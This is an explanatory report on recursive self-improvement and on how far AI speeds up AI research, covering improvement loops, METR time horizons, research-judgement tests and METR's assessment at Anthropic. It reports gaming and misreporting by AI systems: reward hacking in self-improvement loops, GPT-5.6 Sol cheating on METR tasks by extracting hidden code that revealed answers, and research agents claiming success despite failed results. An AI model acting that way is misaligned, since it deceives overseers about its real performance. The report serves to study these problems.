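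The answers for the four systems compare as follows:

| Question | AlphaGo Zero | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What changed? | Weights | Separate programs, some of which help to train Gemini | Scaffold | Scaffold |
| Who set the goal? | People | People, for each problem | People | People |
| Who proposed the changes? | A fixed training method | Gemini models | Earlier agents in the archive | An agent that people had built |
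| Who judged them? | The rules of Go | Human-written evaluators | Coding tests, with people watching for cheating | Private test scores |
| Who supplied computing power and data? | People, though it generated its own games | People | People | People |
| Was it then better at improving? | Yes, within a fixed method | Not shown | Some evidence, no swap test | Inconclusive |
| Did the gain hold outside the loop? | Yes, but only in Go | Yes, in Google's own systems | Yes, more in one direction than the other | Yes, on four benchmarks |

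### How common closed loops are

The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* covers 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 and distinguishes three arrangements. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, which nearly all the papers describe, a program judges the changes while people audit the outcome and decide what to put into use. In the third, called a closed loop, there is no human review. The survey gives no count of closed loops but describes them as sparse for every kind of improvement, and sparsest where AI systems do the research itself. According to the survey, the most consequential closed loops are those in which a system rewrites its own definition of "better". Laboratories publish only part of what they do, so closed loops may be more common than the papers suggest.

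A-Evolve-Training is the closest published case to a laboratory without people. Over several weeks, it ran four rounds of post-training on a model with 30 billion weights. Without human help, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and selected which changes to keep. It came 8th of roughly 4,000 on a public leaderboard, with a score of 0.86 against 0.87 for the best human entry, but people set its objective and the range of changes it could try.

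A loop can improve a system only as far as its judge is reliable, so the survey ranks the kinds of judge by reliability. The most reliable kinds cover the fewest tasks. Proof checkers rank first, followed by running and testing the code, then AI judges, and finally a model's confidence in its own answers.

### How good the evidence is

Chen and colleagues searched for papers on "recursive self-improvement" up to 17 October 2026. They found 173, of which 106 had appeared since the start of September. Among these, 114 reported an experiment with an improvement loop, and 90 called their own system RSI. The researchers graded each of the 90 by the kinds of test it reported, whether or not the results were favourable:

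| Grade | Evidence reported | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No measurement of the change | 2 |
| E1 | A gain only on the tasks used during development | 7 |
| E2 | A test at least partly separate from development | 36 |
| E3 | The above, plus tests across rounds or on repeat runs of the loop | 32 |
| E4 | The above, plus some comparison of improvers with equal budgets | 13 |

Even the top grade doesn't require a swap test. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison, but only 4 started an earlier and a later improver from the same point with the same budget. One of the four, MetaRSI, had the original improver work on one copy of a system and an updated improver work on another. The updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. This is direct evidence that a system can get better at improving, but it covers one step, and recursive self-improvement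 would need many.

An AI assistant did the first round of grading, and its grades made the evidence look better than it was. A person independently graded a random sample of 30 studies, and a third reader settled the 177 disagreements, siding with the person in 174 of them. By the AI's grades, 60% of RSI studies in the full set had tested their system on tasks that played no part in choosing it, and 22% had tested the results of two or more runs of the whole loop. In the corrected sample, the figures were 45% and 14%.

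### How the loops go wrong

A system with a fixed, human-written score gets better only at what that score measures, and will keep raising the score after it stops tracking what people want. Letting the system revise the score is risky too. Of the 14 studies Chen and colleagues found that allowed this, 8 reported no fixed outside standard for the revisions. A-Evolve-Training handled the problem better. Partway through, it detected that changes were raising its internal score to record levels without improving its results elsewhere, and it began to count record scores against a change.

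Gains also tend to level off, because the easy changes run out or the underlying model can't do any better, and sometimes they reverse. The survey describes coding models whose success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero, even though a program was checking their answers correctly. In another experiment it cites, models criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside information. The amount of change in each revision fell by 55%, but one outside check after the third round was enough to raise it again. Levelling off doesn't prove that the improver has stopped getting better, because a system close to the maximum score has little left to gain however good its improver is.

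Reward hacking can be hard to see from inside a loop. In one study that Chen and colleagues cite, a model judging its own answers accepted more and more of them, while its accuracy on a hidden test stayed the same. Judges built on other models accepted the same wrong answers, so a second AI judge is not a dependable safeguard. In a study of robots, changes kept passing their tests, but the robot never completed the task. AIDE² shows that a loop can also reduce reward hacking, although Srikanth and colleagues could not identify which of its rewrites were responsible.

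Finally, only 37% of the RSI studies compared their system with an alternative that had the same resources. Choosing the best of several attempts, as the DGM learned to do, uses more computing power on each task, and the original agent might also have done better with more attempts. Unequal resources can make a large difference. One analysis in the survey tried 34 ways of using extra computing power to improve a model's answers, and the largest gain, 7.1 points, required about 20 times as much computing power.

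### How far people did the driving

People chose the goals and paid for the computing power in all four systems, so the claim that humans drive the improvement is partly right. But people did not design the individual changes, such as Weco AI's seven rewrites or Google's faster matrix multiplication.

The claim is only half right about judging. People wrote the scoring rules, but programs applied them, and in AIDE² the programs did this for eight days without human help. Writing the rules still gives people a lot of control over the direction of the work. A researcher named Yang similarly told Der Spiegel (2026) that people still decide which part of the code an AI system should improve.

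The sceptics' strongest evidence is that people built the improvers in AlphaGo Zero and AIDE², and that the improvers' methods stayed fixed throughout the main runs. The DGM went further by letting improved agents make the next changes, but it could not alter the rules for choosing which agents to modify and which new ones to keep. To refute the sceptics' claim, a system would have to win swap tests over several generations, with each winner making the next round of improvements and people no longer correcting its scores. MetaRSI has taken one such step, towards a goal that people set.

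## Testing whether an AI system can do research without people

In every improvement loop described so far, people decided what counted as "better" before the AI started work. Much of AI research has no measure of success fixed in advance. Researchers have to decide what evidence would answer a question, whether a disappointing result rules out an idea or only a bad version of it, and when to start again. An AI system that improved its successors without people would have to make these decisions too. A test of research ability is more informative when it leaves more of these decisions to the AI, but it is also slower, more expensive and harder to grade.

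| Kind of test | What people fix beforehand | What the AI decides | What a pass shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a published result | Question, method, data and correct answer | How to get the code running | It can operate research software |
| Self-contained technical task | Goal and an automatic check | The method | It can carry a piece of engineering through to the end |
| Optimisation | The score to raise | Which changes to try | It can find improvements where measuring them is cheap |
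| Choosing the next step | The project and its history so far | One decision | It can sometimes see a better direction than a person took |
| Open question | The question | Hypotheses, experiments, conclusions and when to stop | It can do research on a question that people chose |

Models now get close to perfect scores on the first kind of test. In CORE-Bench, a model gets the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. According to Anthropic, success rates rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to nearly 100% fifteen months later.

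### How long a task AI can finish

The best-known measurements of the second kind are METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the idea, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the current procedure:

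1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
2. The AI system makes six separate attempts at each task. A program checks the results, and reviewers look for cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time, then reads off the time at which that chance is 50%.

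The curve has the form *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *P* is the probability of success, *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's time horizon and *b* sets how steeply *P* falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half. If *b* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 94% of one-hour tasks, 67% of eight-hour tasks and 33% of 32-hour tasks.

A 16-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of around that length it always solved a third, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the task, so they are closer to what a freelancer would need than an employee who knows the code.

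Horizons have grown quickly. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours a year after that. METR then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are ten that take people 16 hours each, and *b* is again 1. On average, a model with a 16-hour horizon would solve five of them, one with a 32-hour horizon about seven, and one with a 64-hour horizon eight. One lucky run or one broken task could change the estimate by many hours. METR (2026) had warned in January that its enlarged suite contained relatively few tasks that the newest models failed. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human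 times for the longest tasks are more often guesses. METR labels anything above 16 hours on its chart as unreliable.

Cheating makes the problem worse because the estimate depends so heavily on a few long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated in several ways, including by extracting hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, according to R&D World. METR does not consider any of the three estimates a robust measurement.

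In November 2026 METR replaced the suite. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report that these abilities are also becoming more difficult to measure. The new suite has much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra complete tasks in the new suite that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

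The growth rate is more trustworthy than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the earlier analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could make each horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. METR may also have recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time too, but this has not been tested.

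The same proportional increase in task length can also require very different gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons required little improvement in ability, and the more recent growth is more impressive.

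Even a perfectly measured horizon would mostly describe tasks with clear instructions and an automatic check. METR's *Notes* summarise a study in which software maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had passed their tests and would have rejected about half. Work that passes a test is therefore often not useful, even in ordinary programming that doesn't require research judgement.

### Optimisation, with and without easy gains

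Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup. By April 2026, Mythos Preview reached about a 52-fold speedup. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speedup.

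The comparison may overstate Claude's lead, because 52-fold is Claude's final result, while fourfold is a point that a person passes on the way to a better one. Anthropic doesn't say how far the same person would get in a month. Still, Claude's result on the same exercise rose from 3-fold to 52-fold in under a year, and Claude is plainly better at it than a person with one working day.

METR set agents a harder task: improving code that experts had already spent two years improving. The code came from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set standard on eight chips in the shortest time. Contributors had cut the time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under 2 minutes by April 2026. By then the contest had credited four recent contributions to AI agents, according to METR (2026).

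METR (2026) defined an "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which an agent and a human researcher would achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value only below that budget. Interviews with two leading contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record suggested that a person needs about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500, to achieve a further 1% speedup. METR then ran six models, starting from a record set in March 2026, and spent up to $10,000 on each over five days. It reran their solutions to exclude results that were fast by chance.

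GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had achieved nothing, although their logs showed progress. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300, and GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, with a horizon of $2,300. These contributions are small compared with the roughly $250,000 of labour that people had put into the contest by then.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two newest models' ideas, but those acceptable ideas accounted for only 50 to 60% of the speedup. One was GPT-5.5's new way of loading data, which the maintainer called the "coolest one". Much of the rest was "fiddling with knobs", and some changes were tuned so closely to the contest's target that they would be no use elsewhere.

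The dollar figures are uncertain. If 1% of progress costs $1,000 of human time, Opus 4.8's horizon drops to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also left computing costs out of the human figure, although experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending. A more economical setup would make the agents cheaper, but METR doubts that it would raise the maximum speedup much.

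An agent that beats a person at $1,000 can still lose at $10,000, even if it runs ten times, because its returns fall off faster than the person's as spending rises. METR compares research to picking apples. An agent that can reach only the lower branches picks those apples fast, and then more money adds almost nothing. A person is slower but can reach higher. The expenditure horizon stops existing once agents' returns no longer fall off faster than people's. METR says that if this held across all of frontier AI research, many definitions would count that research as automated.

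The easiest improvements tend to be made first, which also explains how the same generation of AI can deliver a 52-fold speedup in one test and 1.5% in another. In Anthropic's exercise, a person can achieve a fourfold speedup in four to eight hours. Late in the NanoGPT contest, the same amount of work gains between 0.25% and 0.5%. Most of the improvements available in Anthropic's code were still easy ones. A laboratory's main training code is presumably more like NanoGPT's, although new models and chips keep bringing new code that nobody has optimised yet.

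Anthropic's most ambitious project of this kind gave Claude-based agents much more freedom, letting them design every experiment themselves. They studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) and that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined working time, which cost about $18,000.

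Anthropic calls this open-ended research. The agents could choose their methods, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so an agent could always check whether its latest idea had worked. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. This is a common problem with optimising for a score, and anticipating it is part of a good researcher's job.

### Choosing the next step

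Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement directly. Its staff reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude to investigate a problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They picked out 129 moments when the researcher took an unhelpful direction before later recovering. They then showed various Claude models only the work up to that moment and had them propose a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5 won 51% of the comparisons and Mythos Preview won 64%.

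The 51% figure does not mean that Opus 4.5 had matched Anthropic's researchers, because of how Anthropic chose the cases. Suppose a chess coach collects only positions in which a strong player went wrong and asks a pupil for a different move. A pupil who does better in 64% of them has some talent, but this doesn't show that the pupil is the stronger player, because the coach left out the positions in which the player found the right move. Anthropic says the comparison is not like-for-like.

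The test can show a trend because every model faced the same 129 moments. With that many cases, sampling error is about 8 percentage points either way on each score, so the 13-point rise is probably real but not precisely measured. A bigger worry is that the judge, a Claude model, may favour the kind of plan that Claude models write. It had to decide what would have happened because nobody carried out the models' suggestions. A better test would sample decisions at random, include the ones that people got right, and run both suggestions.

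Anthropic's other evidence on open-ended work has a similar weakness. Claude's success rate on the most open-ended programming sessions reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, again with a Claude model as judge. In Anthropic's example, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude traced the problem to one obscure setting in about two hours. This work was difficult and valuable, but it was easy to tell when it was finished because the jobs stopped crashing.

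METR's November tests included tasks without such an end. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

### Answering an open question

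One way to test whether an AI system can carry out a whole research project is to have it write a paper and submit it to a conference whose reviewers don't know who wrote it. In 2025, one of three papers by Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 met the standard for acceptance at a workshop. Another company's system, Zochi, had a paper accepted at a leading natural language processing conference, with some human help in preparing it.

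*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) explains why getting a paper accepted is weak evidence that an AI system can do research. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, twice had two committees review the same papers, and about half of the papers accepted by one committee were rejected by the other. A developer can also submit many papers and mention only the successes. If each paper has a 5% chance of acceptance, submitting twenty gives a 64% chance that at least one is accepted.

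*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), by Dhruv Trehan and Paras Chopra, describes four attempts to produce a machine-learning paper with six AI agents, each handling a stage of the work. Three attempts failed while the agents were building or evaluating the experiment. The fourth led to a paper that a conference for AI-written research accepted. The agents tended to drift towards simpler methods when the planned one proved difficult, and to claim success when the results plainly showed failure.

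Kirgis and colleagues devised a stricter test, called a shadow evaluation. They take the main question from a good paper that is not yet public, give it to an AI agent, and ask the people who wrote the paper to review the agent's answer. The agent can't look the answer up, and the reviewers have spent months on that question.

The test used two papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2026. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control those personas. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data is given a different kind of data from what it was built for. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 for its own running costs, more money for computing, and full internet access. On a scale from 1 to 6, the first paper's reviewer gave Claude's work a 2 and the second paper's reviewer gave it a 1, both clear rejections.

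The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and apart from one bug in the scaffold, they got past every technical obstacle without help. Before the runs, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors. The agents did not fake results, and they gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Their first hypotheses resembled the ones the human researchers had started with.

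The agents went wrong after those first hypotheses ran into trouble. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other considered six approaches to detecting changed data and rejected all of them within 14 hours, based on small tests on artificial data. It had more than 100 hours left but never tried a new approach. It wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work, a conclusion the reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

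A separate AI reviewer read each of the agents' drafts and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the human reviewers raised later. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, whereas a person who is told repeatedly that the main experiment is too weak will usually redo it.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The agents also had to hand in a paper, so they couldn't report that they had found nothing worth publishing. Several of the study's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they disclose this. Even allowing for these limitations, a score of 1 out of 6 is far from success. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold. It found a better dataset, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly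 on switching between ideas, and again produced nothing new of substance.

### A lasting lack of judgement, or a lag

So far, AI systems are better at optimisation than at open research. One explanation is that current training can't produce research judgement, because reinforcement learning works best with checkable answers, which open research rarely provides. The other is that judgement is developing in the same way as coding skill, but later. Anthropic leans towards this second view and points out that models used to be bad at explaining jokes too.

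Models from two companies, running in two different scaffolds, made many of the same mistakes, which gives some support to the case for a lasting gap. When Kirgis and colleagues asked the newer Claude Fable 5 to redesign the scaffold so that the agents would stop making these mistakes, it repeated one of them by making sweeping changes based on a single example. METR's failed evaluation designs are even more recent, from a period when time horizons were doubling every few months.

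But abilities close to research judgement have been improving fast. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules and goal of an unfamiliar game by experiment, without instructions. Opus 4.8, which failed the shadow evaluations, scored 1.5%. Its successor, Opus 5, scored 30.2% in July 2026, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. Trehan and Chopra's agents mostly failed at building and evaluating experiments, while the agents in the shadow evaluations hardly ever failed at building them.

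An agent can also be improving steadily during a run of failures. Suppose a publishable paper requires five separate things to go right. If an agent manages each of them half the time, it produces a good paper in 3% of attempts. If it manages each 80% of the time, it produces one in 33%. Graders who only judge whether the paper is good enough would see almost no successes for a long time, then a sudden improvement.

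The AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations suggest one way the gap might close. If models can judge research better than they can do it, developers could use those judgements as the training signal that open research has lacked. But both papers they reviewed deserved rejection, so the evaluations don't show whether the reviewers can recognise good work or would have rejected anything. Developers could test this inexpensively by giving the reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers.

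A lag seems the more likely explanation, mainly because related abilities are improving and nobody has identified a part of research judgement that stays flat from one model to the next. That is a fairly weak reason, and it doesn't indicate when research judgement would catch up. Kirgis and colleagues plan further runs with newer models, including Fable 5, which they couldn't use for the main study because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research. A rise in scores on fresh questions from 1 and 2 towards 4 over the next few model generations would support the lag explanation. If scores stay flat while time horizons grow from a week to several months, the sceptics will have the stronger case.

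The gap may also matter less to AI development than to academic publishing. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much progress at the frontier depends on open research and how much comes from raising well-defined scores. If most of it comes from raising scores, AI that can't write a decent conference paper could still speed up its developers' work a great deal.

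## Measuring how much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it

The evidence on how much AI speeds up the laboratories that build it is indirect, and most of it comes from the AI companies themselves. Measuring the effect directly would require running the same laboratory twice, once with AI and once without, which nobody can do.

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive people are with AI than without it. It can be much larger than the speedup in progress, which is how much faster the models improve. A researcher who uses AI to write the code for an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still wait a week for the training run, and the experiment may fail.

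### The available measures, from weakest to strongest

| Measure | Example | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Share of code written by AI | Over 80% at Anthropic in May 2026 | Whether the work got any faster |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level at Anthropic | Whether the extra code was worth having |
| Staff estimates of uplift | 4 times at Anthropic in March 2026 | People's errors about their own speed |
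| Share of research compute used by coding agents | A measure from OpenAI | Who chose the experiments, and what came of them |
| Growth of capability scores | 1.9 times the earlier rate at Anthropic | The cause, and progress on tasks without clear answers |

The share of code written by AI is the weakest measure because it doesn't show whether work takes less time. If an engineer used to spend an afternoon writing a program, and now spends an afternoon describing it to Claude and correcting the result, Claude's share rises from 0 to 100% but the work takes just as long. Anthropic counts only lines merged into its production code. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

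Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a broader measure, the share of AI research and development that AI performs. One such figure is the 26% of model development that Claude "leads". A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls such measures relatively useless because having AI changes what work a company does.

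The same problem affects code per engineer. At Anthropic, this was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 and reached eight times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time writing code, and AI makes that half eight times faster. If they keep producing the same mix of work, what used to take a day now takes 9/16 of a day, an uplift of about 1.8. If they still spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, a day's output would have taken four and a half days without AI, an uplift of 4.5. The value to the company lies somewhere between the two, because people do more of a task when it takes less time, including work that was not worth the time before.

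In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic describes this as work that would not otherwise have been done, so it was presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

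A rise in OpenAI's measure, the share of research compute that coding agents use, at least suggests that the company finds the agents' work worthwhile. Chips are scarce, and managers who give them to agents give up experiments that people would have run. But the share doesn't measure what the agents produce. In Kirgis and colleagues' shadow evaluation, GPT-5.6 Sol used its whole budget and produced nothing new of substance. The share also doesn't distinguish an agent that designs an experiment from one that launches an experiment somebody else designed.

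Capability scores are the strongest measure because laboratories are trying to produce better models. However, these scores can rise faster for reasons unrelated to AI's help.

### How people misjudge their own speed

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid the use of AI. The programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%.

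The tools in that trial are long out of date, so the slowdown it found no longer applies. The programmers' misjudgement of AI's effect is more likely to have persisted. They thought the work had taken 0.80 times as long with AI as without it, but it had taken 1.19 times as long, so they overestimated AI's effect on their speed by a factor of about 1.5.

METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools, starting in August 2025, and reported the results in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These figures probably understate the gain. Some programmers refused to join because they might have to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who joined held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, so the tasks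 on which AI helped most were the most likely to be missing. By early 2026 it had become hard to run a fair trial, which made self-reports more important even though researchers had learned to distrust them.

In a March 2026 poll, Anthropic asked 130 research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with having no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. The wording is sensible because it is meant to exclude work that staff would not have taken on without AI. Anthropic still expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. If staff overrated AI by the same factor of 1.5 as METR's programmers, they actually produced about 2.7 times as much, though there is no particular reason to expect the same factor to apply.

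Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what a literal fourfold increase in productivity would mean. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between its present situation and one in which it had no AI but every technical employee worked four times as fast, including in meetings and when thinking. The article describes this as very unlikely.

By October, staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. This figure comes from informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, where people voted with emoji, and a few very large answers could have raised the average. In an earlier Anthropic survey of heavy users, the median uplift was 2 and the mean was over 3, according to a LessWrong comment in *wunan's shortform*.

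Small surveys can also go wrong in more ordinary ways. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that its models posed little risk of automating research. METR objected to the sample size, the framing and the coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best public evidence on how much AI speeds up a leading laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased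 models but did not ask to try the models.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results from many benchmarks into a single capability score for each model. Both indexes estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty by finding the values that best fit the test results. A model that does well on hard benchmarks therefore scores higher than one that does equally well on easy ones.

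METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as in the previous two.

The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty. It covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Capability also has no natural unit, unlike length or weight. If many benchmark tasks are about equally difficult, a small gain in ability lets a model pass many of them at once, and how large a step this counts as depends on how the index spaces the tasks. When METR changed its assumptions about this and other parts of the analysis, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

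The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR says the difference may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

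METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence on this and that Anthropic's staff disagreed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that would take a day or two to set up, and now tried far more ideas. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

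If the pace of progress has risen from 1 to 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2. AI is therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

### What the redactions hide

Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose the removals and list what was missing, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. Its responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

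The redactions make some conclusions much harder to check than others. An outside reader can partly check whether progress has sped up by comparing the scores of Anthropic's released models with independent tests. But METR's reasons for the 80% estimate are redacted, as is the analysis behind its view that no obvious bottleneck stands in the way of further acceleration over the next year. The reader has only METR's judgement on both points, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

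METR's judgement deserves some trust. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. That division is one of the things Anthropic proposes to report publicly itself.

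The strongest sign of METR's independence is its criticism of Anthropic's own account. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In the private version, it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private indicators and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

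The public figure in August was an understatement, although company figures are usually suspected of exaggeration. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent* points out that Anthropic's earlier figures were unaudited and appeared days after it had filed to go public, when a company has an obvious reason to make its product look powerful.

### Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration

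Whether the figure was above or below 2 mattered to Anthropic because its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, defines a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the increase is plausibly due to AI automating that research. In the filing for its share sale, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

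In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks AI has already sped up AI research dramatically. METR is more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of mid-July had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, but agrees that they posed little risk of catastrophe.

METR's public numbers do not settle the matter. They compare recent progress with progress over the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been slow for Anthropic, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. The policy's wording is also unclear about whether a doubling is attributable to AI if AI has made progress 1.7 times as fast and other factors supplied the rest.

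### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers far more than that. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version. The argument has three steps:

1. **Only software has sped up.** The growth rates of training compute and algorithmic efficiency add up to the growth rate of effective compute. Suppose each used to supply half a unit of progress a year. Training compute still supplies half a unit, so to reach two units, efficiency has to supply one and a half, three times as much as before. If efficiency used to supply two-thirds of the progress, it has to grow 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3, to allow for doubt about the size of the speedup and AI's part in it.
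2. **Researchers' labour and computing power matter equally.** Finding better methods takes people to think of them and chips to test them. Cotra uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas function, in which the rate of discovery is proportional to *L*^*a* × *C*^(1−*a*), where *L* is labour and *C* is computing power for experiments. With *a* at one half and *C* unchanged, doubling the rate takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times.
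3. **Ideas get harder to find.** After months of faster progress, researchers have used up the easy improvements sooner than they would have done, while the human workforce has grown only at its old rate. Staying at the new pace therefore takes a larger uplift than reaching it did. Cotra's guess for the present is about 10.

A tenfold uplift in this sense means that every researcher does ten days' worth of thinking, reading, typing and everything else in each day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, because they would get in each other's way.

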